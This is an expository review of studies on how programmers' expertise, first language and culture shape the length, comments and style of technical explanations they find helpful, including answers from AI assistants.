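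With about a dozen novices per message, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Other trials have had mixed results. Moraru describes a large randomised trial by Wang and colleagues in which students who saw AI-enhanced messages repeated their errors 23.1% less often than students who saw standard messages, and needed 34.8% fewer additional attempts to resolve them. Moraru also describes a study by Santos and colleagues in which AI-enhanced messages often did worse than standard ones. So we can't tell from people's liking for a rewritten message whether it will help them fix errors.

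In a study by Nam and colleagues, participants rated the explanation tool as more useful and easier to use than web search, and they got more done with it. But they scored no better on a quiz about the code they had just modified. One participant was surprised "by how little I had to know about (or even read)" the program before changing it.

Longer explanations can also make people trust an answer without good reason. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes experiments in which people judged a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. When people saw the model's default explanations, they tended to overestimate how often it was right. Longer explanations made them even more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people judged the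 answers more accurately.

These weren't programming tasks, where people can at least test the code by running it. It's harder to check the explanation that comes with a fix. A chatbot could supply working code and then wrongly claim, over four confident paragraphs, that `append` saves the list to disk. A beginner or a hurried labeler might prefer that to a correct explanation one sentence long.

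### Which differences cross

The available ratings don't show novices and experts disagreeing about whether short or long help is better. In the error-message experiment, both groups leaned towards the short rewrite. The experts' preference for it over Python's own message was statistically significant on more of the questions about clarity and effort, which could mean that experts prefer it more strongly. But there were also many more experts than novices, and a larger group produces significant results more easily. Moraru adds that some of the "novices" may have been intermediate programmers, which would make the two groups look more alike than true novices and experts are. In the Copilot conversations, predicted satisfaction was higher for expert-level answers among users at every level of expertise.

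Two findings offer weak evidence that preferences reverse with expertise. Copilot users wrote more when the chatbot's level matched their own, but this measures engagement and may not reflect preference. Among developers who judged explanations of failed builds, preferences for context or concision varied with experience, but the group was small and was not given two answers to rank. None of these studies asked students and professionals to choose between a short and a long answer to the same question.

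Comparing the Auckland students, who liked detail, with the professionals, who asked for concise summaries, wouldn't reliably fill that gap, because the two groups were doing different things. The students were reading working code for a course, while the professionals were looking at something that had broken. When Moraru and colleagues gave novices something broken, the novices also leaned towards the short message. People's tasks may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of expertise, and a first-year student with an assignment due in an hour may want much the same answer as a professional.

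## Comments in code and who finds them useful

Comments allow a more direct comparison of novices and experts than length does, because Figl and colleagues had both groups rate the same styles of commented and uncommented code. Professionals who maintain code often sound less keen on comments than the participants in that experiment, but most of the evidence for this is their own remarks.

### What a comment does for its reader

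Programmers can read code from the bottom up, working out what each line does and joining the lines into larger pieces until they understand the code's purpose. They can also read from the top down, guessing the purpose first and then scanning the code for signs that confirm it, which researchers call beacons. According to Figl and colleagues, people more often read unfamiliar code from the bottom up. The code in an answer from a stranger or a chatbot is usually unfamiliar.

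Here is the repaired function from the default-list question with no comments:

```python
def add(item, items=None):
    if items is None:
        items = []
    items.append(item)
    return items
```

An experienced Python programmer can check this at a glance. A beginner has to start at the bottom, and inline comments put help next to the lines that need it:

```python
def add(item, items=None):  # a default of [] would be shared between calls
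    if items is None:       # the caller gave no list
        items = []          # so make a new one for this call
    items.append(item)
    return items
```

Block comments have more room, so they can also tell a top-down reader what to expect before the code starts:

```python
# Add an item to a list and return the list.
# Python makes a default value only once, when it runs the def line.
# With items=[], every call that gives no list would share the same one.
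def add(item, items=None):
    # The caller gave no list, so make a new one for this call.
    if items is None:
        items = []
    items.append(item)
    return items
```

Neither version has a comment on the `append` line. A comment such as `# append the item to items` would help someone who had never seen `append`, because it translates the line into English. An expert would learn nothing from it but would still have to read it. The comment can also become false if somebody later changes the line to `items.insert(0, item)`, which puts the item at the front, and forgets to update the comment. The next reader then has to work out whether the code or the comment is wrong.

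Figl and colleagues cite a study by Jabrayilzade and colleagues, who looked for faults in 899 inline comments from three Java projects. The most common faults were misdescribing the code and stating the obvious.

### Ratings on a simulated Stack Overflow

Figl and colleagues built an imitation of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They recruited 91 participants, mostly through a university mailing list, LinkedIn and their own contacts. The participants read three questions about Python: how to write a guessing game, how to find the fourth most common word in a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, and how to handle errors.

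Each question had three answers that did the same job with different code. One had block comments, one had inline comments and one had none. The researchers rotated the comment styles among the programs so a style wouldn't get higher ratings merely because it came with the best code. Participants rated every answer from 1 (not helpful at all) to 7 (very helpful).

The 30 novices gave block comments an average rating of 5.60 and no comments 4.07. For the 61 experts, who needed only two years' programming experience to count as experts, the averages were 5.48 and 4.39. Both groups rated inline comments in between, so the difference is one of degree. The groups differed clearly only in how much higher they rated block comments than inline comments. In the researchers' statistical model, that gap was 0.50 points smaller among experts (p = 0.042).

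The lead of block comments over no comments was also 0.43 points smaller among experts, but this could be chance (p = 0.09). The difference between inline comments and no comments hardly differed between the groups (p = 0.723). With three such comparisons, one p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence that the groups differ even in degree.

The researchers had expected comments in general to matter more to novices than to experts, but the results did not support this, and they rejected the hypothesis. The paper's wording is confusing here because the hypothesis as printed is only that less experienced people find commented code more helpful than uncommented code, which the novices plainly did.

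The experts rated block comments highest, even though the ones in the experiment weren't especially good. The sample that Figl and colleagues print describes the guessing game almost line by line. For instance, a comment that a variable will be set to a random integer appears directly above the line that sets it.

They may have done so because a person with two years' experience isn't much of an expert, or because a little redundancy does no harm in a short answer that you read once. In the printed samples, there were also more block comments than inline ones, and the block comments sounded more like a tutor's. So the experiment can't separate the effect of a comment's position from the effect of how much it explains.

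Afterwards, participants rated from 0 to 100 how important various features were when choosing an answer. The written explanation above the code had the highest average rating, 69.6. Ratings for block and inline comments didn't differ significantly. An earlier survey of 102 people by Huang and colleagues, which Figl and colleagues cite, also found no considerable difference in how helpful people thought the two were. The preference for block comments seems to depend on seeing actual code, or perhaps this particular code.

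### Using commented code

People can rate code without acting on their rating, so it's useful to know whether they do. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, measured how much AI-written code programmers copied. They recruited 173 people online whose primary language was English and gave each one of five JavaScript puzzles from the practice site LeetCode. Participants first spent up to ten minutes working on the puzzle alone. Then they saw a correct solution by GPT-4, with or without comments, and could use all, some or none of it to revise their own.

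The researchers compared each final program with the AI's solution. They counted identical lines and used a plagiarism detector to find similar structure. For each measure, they calculated what share of the participant's code matched the AI's and what share of the AI's code matched the participant's, then combined the four numbers into one score. Both measures ignored comments, so pasting them in couldn't raise the score.

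People copied more when the solution had comments. Their copying score was 0.336 higher (p = 0.027), which is about a third of a standard deviation, since scores of this type normally have a standard deviation of 1. Expertise had no significant effect on copying and didn't significantly change the effect of comments (interaction −0.015, p = 0.922).

The paper describes the model as a whole as significant but gives p = 0.46. This is probably a misprint for 0.046, since the reported F value of 2.724 corresponds to a p of about 0.046. Even if the model is significant, comments, expertise and their interaction together explain only about 5% of the variation in how much people copied.

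An interaction close to zero also doesn't prove that comments work equally well for everyone. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction, calculated from the printed figures, runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.3. For someone one standard deviation more expert than the average participant, the effect of comments could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the average.

Li and colleagues suggest that comments help novices understand the code, and that experts take comments as a sign of quality. They didn't test either explanation. Differences in the code itself could also explain the result, since the researchers produced the two versions with separate instructions to GPT-4. GPT-4's solutions in this experiment were all correct, but if comments make code look trustworthy, they might also persuade people to copy code with a bug in it.

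The two experiments partly support each other. One measured opinions and the other behaviour, and in both, comments appealed to more and less experienced people alike. But neither sample had many experts. Half of Li and colleagues' participants had programmed for three years or less, and although 46% worked in IT, the median experience with JavaScript was a year and a half. Both experiments also used short programs that participants had never seen before and would not see again.

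### What experienced readers look at

Eye-tracking gives some idea of whether experienced programmers read comments or just tolerate them. For their 1990 paper *How Do We Read Algorithms?*, Crosby and Stelovsky recorded the eye movements of 19 people reading a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. Ten were in their second semester of computer science. The other nine were graduate students and one recent PhD.

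The less experienced group spent 44% of their viewing time on the comments. The more experienced group spent 35%, which is still a lot for people assumed not to need them. The more experienced group also looked at the most complicated statements 68% more often than the less experienced group did, which fits the idea that experts go to the lines where something unusual might be happening.

These three comments were also worth reading, because none simply repeated a line of code. Two stated conditions the code relied on, such as the list being in order, and the third gave the purpose of the next step.

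Crosby and Stelovsky found that both beginners and experienced readers included people who concentrated on code and people who concentrated on comments. One experienced reader hardly looked at the comments, while another used them extensively and had a scanning pattern strikingly like a beginner's. Experience alone didn't reliably predict which kind of reader someone was.

Looking at comments for longer doesn't necessarily mean finding them useful, because people also look longer at things they find hard, and comments take up space. *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* (Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 2002) reports a similar experiment, also with 19 people, in which comments drew the most looks but were also the largest part of the program. After the researchers adjusted for length, the experienced group looked most at the complex statements, while novices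 made little distinction between kinds of line.

A more recent study had no expert group, but it did test whether reading comments helped. *The effect of comments on program comprehension* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 20 computer science students as they worked out what 12 Java programs would print. Up to 23% of their looks were at comments, and most students looked at the code first. They rated the comments as helpful, but the effect on their performance ranged from a 30% drop to a 34% gain, depending on the program.

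### Professionals at work

The largest test with professionals found almost no benefit from comments. In *Commenting Source Code*, Nielebock, Krolikowski and colleagues gave 227 professionals and 50 novices up to nine small Java tasks, in which they had to use, repair or extend 7 to 27 lines of code. The code had no comments, comments on particular statements, or a comment describing the whole method (a named piece of code that does one job). The researchers took care that the comments didn't just repeat the code, and they replaced informative names with ones like `foo`, which should have made comments more useful.

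Comments made no consistent difference to speed or correctness in either group. In the one task where they clearly affected the professionals' correctness, they lowered it. Without comments, 63 of 66 professionals solved the task, compared with 56 of 72 who had comments on the statements. The researchers suspect that those comments were confusing because they referred to a prefix and a suffix, while the two variables held the input and the output. Many participants dropped out, and only 66 had usable results for every task they should have done, so the study could have missed small benefits, especially among the novices.

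The professionals nevertheless expected comments to help. When asked about each kind of comment, they answered 132 times that it saved them time and 37 times that it slowed them down. They were more sceptical in their free-text remarks. Thirteen professionals wrote that good names matter more than comments, twelve that they mistrusted comments, and six that they had ignored them. Six said that comments were useful or would have been. Only one novice reported ignoring the comments, and none expressed mistrust.

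This kind of mistrust comes from experience with old code. Programmers who have been misled by outdated comments a few times learn to check the code itself, so comments save them less time. Nielebock and colleagues also describe a 2014 experiment by Salviulo and Scanniello in which 18 students and 12 professionals worked on a medium-sized Java game. The students stressed the importance of comments, while the professionals tended to ignore them. This is the closest thing here to a real disagreement between the groups, but the experiment was small.

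AI assistants have made the question more pressing because they add comments freely. *Echoes of AI* (2025) compared developers who changed a Java program with and without an AI assistant, and found that 79% of those with AI added comments, compared with 54% of those without. The paper calls the surface-level comments typical of AI noisy and of limited value to human readers, and warns that they can stop matching the code. This is the researchers' opinion, since they didn't measure what readers thought of the comments.

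*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) takes a similar view. Its scheme for classifying code changes by AI agents has a category called "excessive documentation", for comments that the reference solution lacks. The category covers comments that explain obvious code or describe what changed instead of why.

The default-list repair shows why the second sort of comment is a nuisance. `# changed the default from [] to None` is a good comment in a chatbot's answer, where the person asking can see the old version and wants to know what is different. In a file that a team maintains, the old version is gone, and in six months the comment will describe a line the reader has never seen. A comment explaining that a default of `[]` would be shared between calls stays useful for longer, because it might stop somebody from changing the default back.

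A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured whether professionals delete these comments or forbid their AI tools to write them. It found only researchers' complaints and a category for classifying the problem, which is anecdotal evidence at best. Li and colleagues noticed a hint of the opposite: most of their participants copied the AI's comments along with its code. However, they didn't count this systematically, and the participants didn't have to maintain the code.

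## First language and the cost of reading technical English

Two programmers can know Python equally well and still want different answers to the same question about a bug, because one grew up speaking English and the other reads it as a second language. The second programmer has to work out what each English sentence means before thinking about the bug. According to cognitive load theory, working out the English uses some of the working memory needed to understand the bug, so an explanation that is easy for the native speaker may tire the second-language reader.

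Becker (2019) points out in *Parlez-vous Java?* that students who have to mentally translate concepts into their own language understand less, especially during a lecture. Unlike listeners, readers can go back over a hard sentence, so translating a written answer probably slows them down more than it reduces their understanding. Becker also rewrites the traditional first Java program with Irish words to show English speakers what they take for granted. The instruction that prints a message becomes `Córas.amach.priontáilln`.

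First language is only a rough guide to this cost, because many people read English fluently as a second language.

### Shorter or easier

Suppose that every answer to the default-list question contains the two-line fix, and only the explanation varies. A programmer in a hurry might write this, in 18 words:

> A mutable default will bite you: Python evaluates it at def time, so it sticks around between calls.

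"Bite" and "sticks around" are idioms that a dictionary may not help with. The reader probably knows the ordinary meaning of "bite" but may not realise that it means something else here. The sentence also uses the technical terms "mutable" and "def time" without explaining them.

The explanation in the first section has much the same meaning but no idioms, and at 20 words it is two words longer: "Python makes the default list once, when it defines the function, so every call that gives no list shares it." Its only technical words are ones that a Python programmer needs anyway.

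Defining a term costs more. "Mutable" is a useful word here, because only a default that can change causes this bug. A dictionary can cause it and a number can't. Keeping the word and explaining it takes 44 words:

> Python makes the default list only once, when it runs the `def` line. A list is mutable, which means that a program can change it. Every call that gives no list uses this same list. So items from earlier calls are still in it.

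This version is more than twice as long as either of the others, but each sentence is easier. A reader who asks for something "short and simple" can't have both if they need the definition. The long version may be quicker to read if they would have to use a dictionary twice to understand the short one.

An experienced programmer from Brazil may have seen "mutable" hundreds of times but never "bite" in this sense, while a beginner from Ohio may know "bite" but not "mutable". Both might ask for "simpler English", but the Brazilian needs plain wording and the beginner needs a definition. Plain wording looks like the safer default, since native speakers lose almost nothing by it. Definitions are more likely to divide readers, because people who know the term have to read past them. These are predictions from the theory, and readers' ratings could prove them wrong.

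### What learners ask for

*Non-Native English Speakers Learning Computer Programming* (Guo, 2018), the best-known survey on the subject, analysed 840 responses from visitors to a programming education website. The respondents came from 86 countries and had 74 native languages. Non-native speakers reported trouble reading instructional materials, communicating about technical topics, reading and writing code, and learning English and programming at the same time.

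They wanted simplified English without culturally specific slang, more visuals and multimedia, code examples that don't depend on one culture, and inline dictionaries. An inline dictionary makes an answer easier to read without making it longer, because it shows a definition only to readers who ask for it. A picture of two calls sharing one list would also explain the bug in very little English.

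About 22% of the respondents were native English speakers. Of the others, 83% rated their English reading as proficient or fully fluent, and only 3% called themselves beginners. So the wish for simpler English comes from a group that mostly reads English well and includes few people who know little of it. The survey is also about teaching materials, and learners may want those to be fuller than an answer to a single question.

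Chatbots have since let people ask for help in almost any language. *Leveraging LLM Tutoring Systems for Non-Native English Speakers in Introductory CS Courses* (Villegas Molina, Montalvo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial of a tutor based on GPT-3.5 that gave students guidance but not solutions. The students were taking an accelerated introduction to computer science, meant for people who had programmed before, at a North American university. Of the 170 who answered the surveys, 61 were non-native English speakers.

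One survey question comes close to measuring how much explanation people want. Students rated their agreement that the tutor gave "just enough information" to continue without providing the answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. Native speakers averaged 3.67 and non-native speakers 3.77, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.50). The groups didn't differ significantly on any of the other questions either.

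That is weak evidence against a large difference. The question mixes how much information was given with whether solutions were withheld, and students didn't have a longer or shorter version to compare. Everyone in the study was coping with a university course taught in English. The researchers didn't match the two groups on programming skill.

Two-thirds of the non-native speakers agreed that they didn't know the technical terms in their own language, and about half found computing ideas difficult to understand in it. One student preferred to use English because they had "0 ideas how each terms translate". For these students, a full translation would replace familiar English terms with unfamiliar ones. An explanation in Mandarin that kept "mutable" in English, for example, might suit them better. About 42% said they would be more likely to use their own language if the answers kept the English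 terms, though 32% disagreed.

Only 25 of the 269 questions (9%) that non-native speakers asked the tutor were in a language other than English, and 17 of those 25 mixed in some English, mostly Java keywords. Anyone who sorted chatbot conversations by language would therefore count most of these students' questions as English and might assume that native speakers wrote them.

The non-native speakers also used the tutor less, averaging 7.3 questions per student who signed up, compared with 9.8 for native speakers. Villegas Molina and colleagues call the difference significant, but their test treats every question as independent, so a few native speakers who asked very many questions could have produced the gap.

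### Writing the question in another language

Prather, Leinonen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier*, asked students to prompt ChatGPT in their own languages. Each student saw a picture of what a program should do, such as shifting every letter in a word, and had to describe it well enough for the model to write working code. Students had three tasks and could try as often as they liked.

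| Language | Tasks solved, out of those attempted | Native-language prompts that produced correct code |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 59 of 62 | 76 of 428 (18%) |
| Chinese | 19 of 28 | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Arabic | 54 of 82 | 55 of 1,123 (5%) |

Students writing in Arabic solved about the same share of tasks as those writing in Chinese, but they needed far more attempts. Prather and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contained too little Arabic. The comparison is rough because the Chinese speakers were postgraduates and the others undergraduates, and the Arabic speakers were generating Java while the others used Python. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, since it lists 42 students attempting the first task in Arabic after reporting that 34 took part.

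The students' comments apply more widely than the scores. Several found it easier to express themselves in their own language but thought the model understood English better. Others were so used to programming in English that using their own language hindered them. One said it "felt like I was translating my own thoughts". Another found English slower but more accurate, because it forced them to organise what they wanted to say.

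All of this concerns writing a question, and someone who struggles to write English may read it comfortably. So we can't tell from the study whether these students would have wanted a long or short answer.

Later work hasn't settled that either. *Lost in Transcription* (Havare, Mittal et al., 2026) surveyed 53 first-year engineering students in India, none of whom had English as a first language, and 49.1% preferred a programming tool with multilingual support. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) asked 42 multilingual students, most of them from Curaçao, which language they preferred in different settings. The most common choices were Papiamentu with family and friends, Dutch at university and English with AI. This result is another reason not to assume that people want a chatbot to answer in their first language, although the question wasn't about technical help.

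Shen, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students*, built a tutor that gives every answer in both English and Mandarin, so it doesn't have to choose between them. Each answer is also supposed to end with a glossary of difficult terms and error messages. A student can read whichever version is easier and use the other to check a term, but the answer is about twice as long, even without the glossary.

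The researchers tested the tutor on 91 questions from a data science course and judged about 84% of its answers correct and helpful. No students used the tutor in the test, so we don't know whether Mandarin speakers would welcome the extra text or find it a nuisance.

The evidence on bilingual teaching is mixed. Shen and colleagues cite a four-week experiment in India in which teaching in English and Tamil lowered students' cognitive load and improved their understanding of programming. Prather and colleagues, citing other studies, write that students enjoy learning in their native language but don't seem to learn more.

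### How hard the English is

*How Natural Language Proficiency Shapes GenAI Code for Software Engineering Tasks* (Rojpaisarnkit, Fan and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how good a reader's English must be to understand a chatbot's answers. The researchers had three models write a one-paragraph description of each of 164 small Python problems, then graded the paragraphs on the Common European Framework, a scale of language ability from A1 (beginner) to C2 (proficient).

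Of the 492 descriptions, 291 came out at B2 (upper intermediate), 200 higher and one lower. Rojpaisarnkit and colleagues conclude that readers need at least B2 English to understand such descriptions comfortably.

That may be too pessimistic, because they graded each paragraph by its single hardest word. One B2 word in a paragraph of beginners' English makes the whole paragraph B2. This is partly reasonable, since one unknown word can hide the point of an explanation, but the reader may be able to guess the word or may know it from programming. The method also ignores grammar and makes long texts look harder, because every extra sentence might contain a difficult word. Adding a plain definition can never lower an answer's grade. The paragraphs also described programming problems, so explanations of bugs might score differently.

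The researchers then told the models to rewrite their descriptions at A1 level. Only one of the 492 rewrites reached it, and 433 were still at B2. Some of this is unavoidable when the text must keep its technical words, but the result also suggests that asking a chatbot for "beginner's English" may not simplify the text much.

Simpler prompts also led to less correct code. The models wrote programs from the A1 rewrites and from a second set rewritten at C2 level. On the stricter of two test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 83.5% of programs correct with the C2 prompts and 69.5% with the A1 prompts. GPT-4o got 76.2% and 70.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 88.4% and 85.4%. Claude's gap is five problems out of 164, which could be chance.

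One of the printed examples suggests that the models may be confused by missing detail rather than by plain English. The problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. In the C2 version the function "will return" True or False, while in the A1 version it "says" True or False, which could mean printing the word. The C2 version also explains that no two numbers differ by less than 0.5, while the A1 version explains only that no two numbers "are close".

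The A1 version is easier to read and about a third shorter because it leaves out details, so the lower scores may come from lost information. A careful writer could have kept the details in simple words, at greater length. The researchers also report no scores for the original descriptions, so we can't tell how much the simplifying hurt and how much the C2 rewriting helped.

GPT-4o also wrote simpler code when the prompt was in simpler English. It wrote 40 programs that used only the most basic Python when given the A1 prompts, and 16 when given the C2 prompts. The other two models showed no significant effect. A model that does this could give an expert programmer beginner's code because the expert writes plain English. All three models are old, so current ones may not do this.

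### Comments outside English

A reader who uses another language instead of English may get worse code comments from a model. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed a comment from each of 500 code files in each of five human languages and had five small models write replacements. Programmers who were native or near-native speakers of the language then graded the new comments. A correct comment had to contain everything in the original, and a partly correct one had a small error such as a misspelling.

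| Language | Correct, CodeGemma | Correct, all five models | Incorrect, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81% | 64% | 8% |
| Dutch | 60% | 47% | 34% |
| Polish | 54% | 39% | 30% |
| Greek | 52% | 28% | 45% |
| Chinese | 11% | 12% | 48% |

CodeGemma, the best of the five models in English, wrote 406 correct comments in English and 55 in Chinese. Another 221 of its Chinese comments were partly correct.

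The kind of error also differed by language. Greek comments had about 15 times as many language errors as English ones, so a Greek reader would often notice that something was wrong. Chinese comments had hardly any language errors but many errors of meaning, including invented facts and missing details. Someone who chose Chinese because it was easier to read could accept a false comment because it was well written.

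These percentages exaggerate what a chatbot user would see today. The models were small and hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers had to supply the first few characters or words of each comment to stop the models from writing in English. The files and the people marking them also differed between languages, so some of the gap could come from harder files or stricter marking.

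Larger models have a different problem. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek and Claude on 460 programming tasks in English, Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. Code from the non-English prompts wasn't necessarily less correct, and Chinese prompts consistently did best on one set of Python tasks. But the comments and the text inside the programs were often in English or a mixture of languages instead of the language of the prompt.

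So a Spanish speaker who asks about the default list in Spanish may get code comments in English. Whether that is a fault depends on who will read the code. A student who wants to understand the bug would presumably prefer Spanish. A programmer who will paste the function into an international project may need English. According to Python's style guide, programmers from non-English-speaking countries should write comments in English.

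That custom is weakening. *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here* (Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu, 2026) examined code from 62,500 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The share of comments in languages other than English rose from 3.6% in 2015 to 11.9% in 2025, while the names of variables and functions stayed mostly English. English-dominant projects still tend to attract more attention and more contributors, so a programmer may write comments in English for other people's sake, even if they would rather read their own language.

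### Longer answers in French

Models also write more in some languages than in others. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in six languages, three times each. The answers averaged 266 words in French, 240 in Spanish, 239 in Italian, 220 in Romanian, 213 in English and 205 in German. The French answers were 30% longer than the German ones.

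The model's long answers in French don't show that French speakers prefer long answers, because nobody asked French or German speakers what they thought of them. The lengths in both languages could come from the texts the model learned from or from the way its developers trained it, regardless of what readers in either language prefer.

Word counts don't compare well across languages either. "Gradient descent", a method for training neural networks, is one word in German (*Gradientenabstieg*), two in English and three in French (*descente de gradient*). A German answer can therefore contain as much as a French one in fewer words. Also, only one of the 12 prompts asked for a technical explanation, while others asked for emotional support or a description of a rainy afternoon.

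Even a perfect measure of length would reflect the language of the conversation, which may not be the user's first language. A French speaker who asks in English gets an English answer, and the students in the tutoring trial asked in English nine times out of ten.

A few searches turned up no study comparing the answer lengths preferred by programmers with equal skill but different first languages. Such a study would have to test each person's programming and English reading separately, then have everyone choose between the same answers. Otherwise, if non-native speakers chose the 44-word explanation of the default list, nobody could tell whether they needed help with the English or the Python.

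## Whether culture changes how much explanation people want

Programmers in Shanghai and Munich may both read technical English easily and still expect different things from an explanation, because they grew up with different textbooks, teachers and manuals. Some well-known theories of culture predict this difference, but the evidence is limited. Most of it comes from people using manuals, not chatbots, and a search found no study that gave people from several cultures a short and a long answer to the same technical question.

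### What the theories predict

In 1976 the anthropologist Edward Hall distinguished between high-context and low-context cultures. People in a high-context culture leave much of their meaning unsaid and expect others to infer it from the situation and what they already know, while people in a low-context culture put more of it into words. Researchers usually describe East Asian cultures as high-context and Western ones as low-context.

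Li, de Jong and Karreman (2015) suggest in *Cultural Differences and User Instructions* that Western readers might need explicit, detailed instructions in manuals, while Chinese readers might be used to more general ones. They add that nobody had tested this.

According to another theory, from the psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues, East Asians tend to think holistically, trying to understand a thing as a whole, while Westerners tend to think analytically, taking it apart. If so, culture would mainly affect the order in which people want things explained. A holistic reader with the default-list bug might want to start with how Python treats functions in general, and an analytic reader with `items=[]`.

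The two theories can lead to opposite predictions about length. Hall's suggests that a Chinese reader needs less spelled out. But Li, de Jong and Karreman also describe an argument that holistic thinking leads Chinese writers to give more context for new ideas, which would make an answer longer. So one theory or the other could explain whichever length Chinese readers turned out to prefer.

An answer can also be more explicit without being much longer or deeper. Chinese writers can often put clauses side by side and let the reader infer the connection, where English writers would add a "so" or a "therefore". In the first style, an answer might be, "Python makes the default list once. Later calls use the same list. 'milk' is still there." In the second, it might be, "Python makes the default list once, so later calls use the same list, which is why 'milk' is still there." The second version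 is more explicit, but it is only four words longer and contains no new facts about Python.

It's also unclear how well Hall's theory applies to technical help. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) measures high-context style by how indirectly people write and how much they soften their requests. Someone who asks a colleague for a file indirectly may still want a direct explanation of a bug. And people can leave things unsaid only when they share some background, which a programmer and a chatbot may not.

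*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) uses the distinction only as a rough guide, warning that it can treat cultures as uniform and reduce context to two categories.

### What writers produce

*Cultural Differences Between Chinese and Western User Instructions* (Li, de Jong and Karreman, 2020) compared 50 Chinese and 50 Western manuals for household appliances. The Chinese manuals had more content that went beyond helping the user, including more advertising, more attempts to build a relationship with the customer and more material for technical experts. They also had more pictures meant to entertain, such as cartoons.

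The Western manuals had a stricter structure. They used more levels of headings, divided procedures more carefully into steps and put more tips and warnings in boxes. Both sets of manuals had about the same number of headings, although some earlier, less formal studies had reported fewer in Chinese documents.

None of this shows what readers want, because writers may be following habit. In their 2015 paper, Li, de Jong and Karreman point out that technical writing was still a young profession in China, where few writers had specialised training. Some of the differences may therefore come from writers' training rather than readers' preferences. Habits and preferences can also reinforce each other, since readers may come to like the kind of manual they know.

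The same caution applies to chatbots. Baluta, who found that Claude wrote longer answers in French than in German, also found lists in 75% of the French answers and 64% of the German ones. Baluta links this difference to German academic writing conventions, but with only 36 answers in each language, it amounts to four answers (27 against 23).

### Giving readers both kinds of manual

To separate readers' preferences from writers' habits, researchers have to give Western and Chinese readers manuals in both cultures' styles. Li, de Jong and Karreman first tried this in 2015 with 40 Western and 40 Chinese students at a Dutch university, who had to use an unfamiliar translation program. Neither group performed better with instructions in its own culture's style or liked them more. But the instructions were only three pages long, participants were reluctant to use them, and all the Chinese students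 were living in the Netherlands.

The second experiment, reported in *Cultural Differences and the Structure of User Instructions* (Li, de Jong and Karreman, 2021), fixed most of these problems. It involved 127 students in three groups: Chinese students in China who had never been abroad, Chinese students in the Netherlands who had lived in the West for at least a year, and Westerners. The students had 30 minutes to complete six tasks in Excel, such as ranking 999 cities by population and summarising a company's sales.

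Each student received one of two versions of an eight-page manual, chosen at random. The Western version had several levels of headings, numbered steps and boxes for tips. The Chinese version had fewer levels of headings, but they were more prominent. Its steps ran together in ordinary paragraphs, and its tips were part of the main text. The content was otherwise the same.

All the Chinese students read the manual in Chinese, so they didn't have to read in a second language. The Westerners read it in English, which they spoke natively or fluently. But this meant the groups differed in language as well as culture, and a slightly better or worse translation could have affected the comparison.

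Each group of students completed between 79% and 88% of the tasks on average, whichever manual they had. Having a manual in the style of their own culture made no significant difference to how many tasks students completed (p = 0.68), how efficiently they worked (p = 0.62), or how satisfied they were with the manual or with Excel. The difference in their ratings of the manual's usability came closest to significance (p = 0.10).

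The experiment had only about 21 students for each combination of group and manual, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the match between student and manual accounted for less than 1% of the variation in tasks completed, as calculated from the printed figures.

The students also wore eye-tracking glasses, which showed that the groups read differently:

| Part of the manual | Who the researchers expected to look more | What they found |
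|---|---|---|
| Table of contents | Westerners | Westerners looked much more |
| Headings | Westerners | Westerners looked more than the Chinese students in China |
| Background information | Chinese students | Westerners looked more |
| Pictures | Chinese students | Chinese students looked more often, but not significantly longer in total |
| Text of the instructions | Westerners | No significant difference |

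The background information was a page about the guide and the new features in Excel, which didn't help with the tasks. Li, de Jong and Karreman suggest that the Chinese students skipped it because they had learned from other manuals that such pages rarely help. If so, manual writers' habits had shaped how people read, but not how well they did the tasks or how satisfied they were.

The experiment varied structure but not length. For the default-list question, that would be like comparing five numbered steps with the same five steps in a paragraph. The experiment didn't include a shorter version, like the two-line fix, so Hall's prediction about how much detail people need remains untested.

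### Pictures, phones and an epilator

Readers from different cultures do disagree about some parts of a manual. In *Getting the Picture* (2021), 158 people, probably the same students recruited for the Excel experiment, rated 15 pictures shown in instructions. Chinese participants valued pictures more than Westerners did and liked cartoon-like ones more, while Westerners liked strictly practical ones more. This method detects differences in taste better than the Excel experiment does, because everyone rated all the pictures, whereas each student in the Excel experiment saw only one manual.

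These could still be differences of degree, since Chinese readers can like cartoons more than Westerners do and still prefer a practical diagram.

An older study bears more directly on whether people want a lesson or a quick answer. Honold (1999), in *Learning How to Use a Cellular Phone*, held focus groups with 26 Chinese and 24 German phone users, along with a questionnaire and usability tests. The Chinese users cared most about step-by-step information on the basic functions, while the Germans wanted a quick, clear overview of everything the phone could do. The Chinese users mainly turned to the sales clerk for help, and the Germans to the manual.

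This is nearly the reverse of what the theories predict, which is that high-context readers need less spelled out and holistic readers want the overview. The Chinese users may have wanted steps for reasons unrelated to culture, such as having less experience with mobile phones, which were still new to many people in 1999. Being able to ask a sales clerk questions may also change what people want from a manual.

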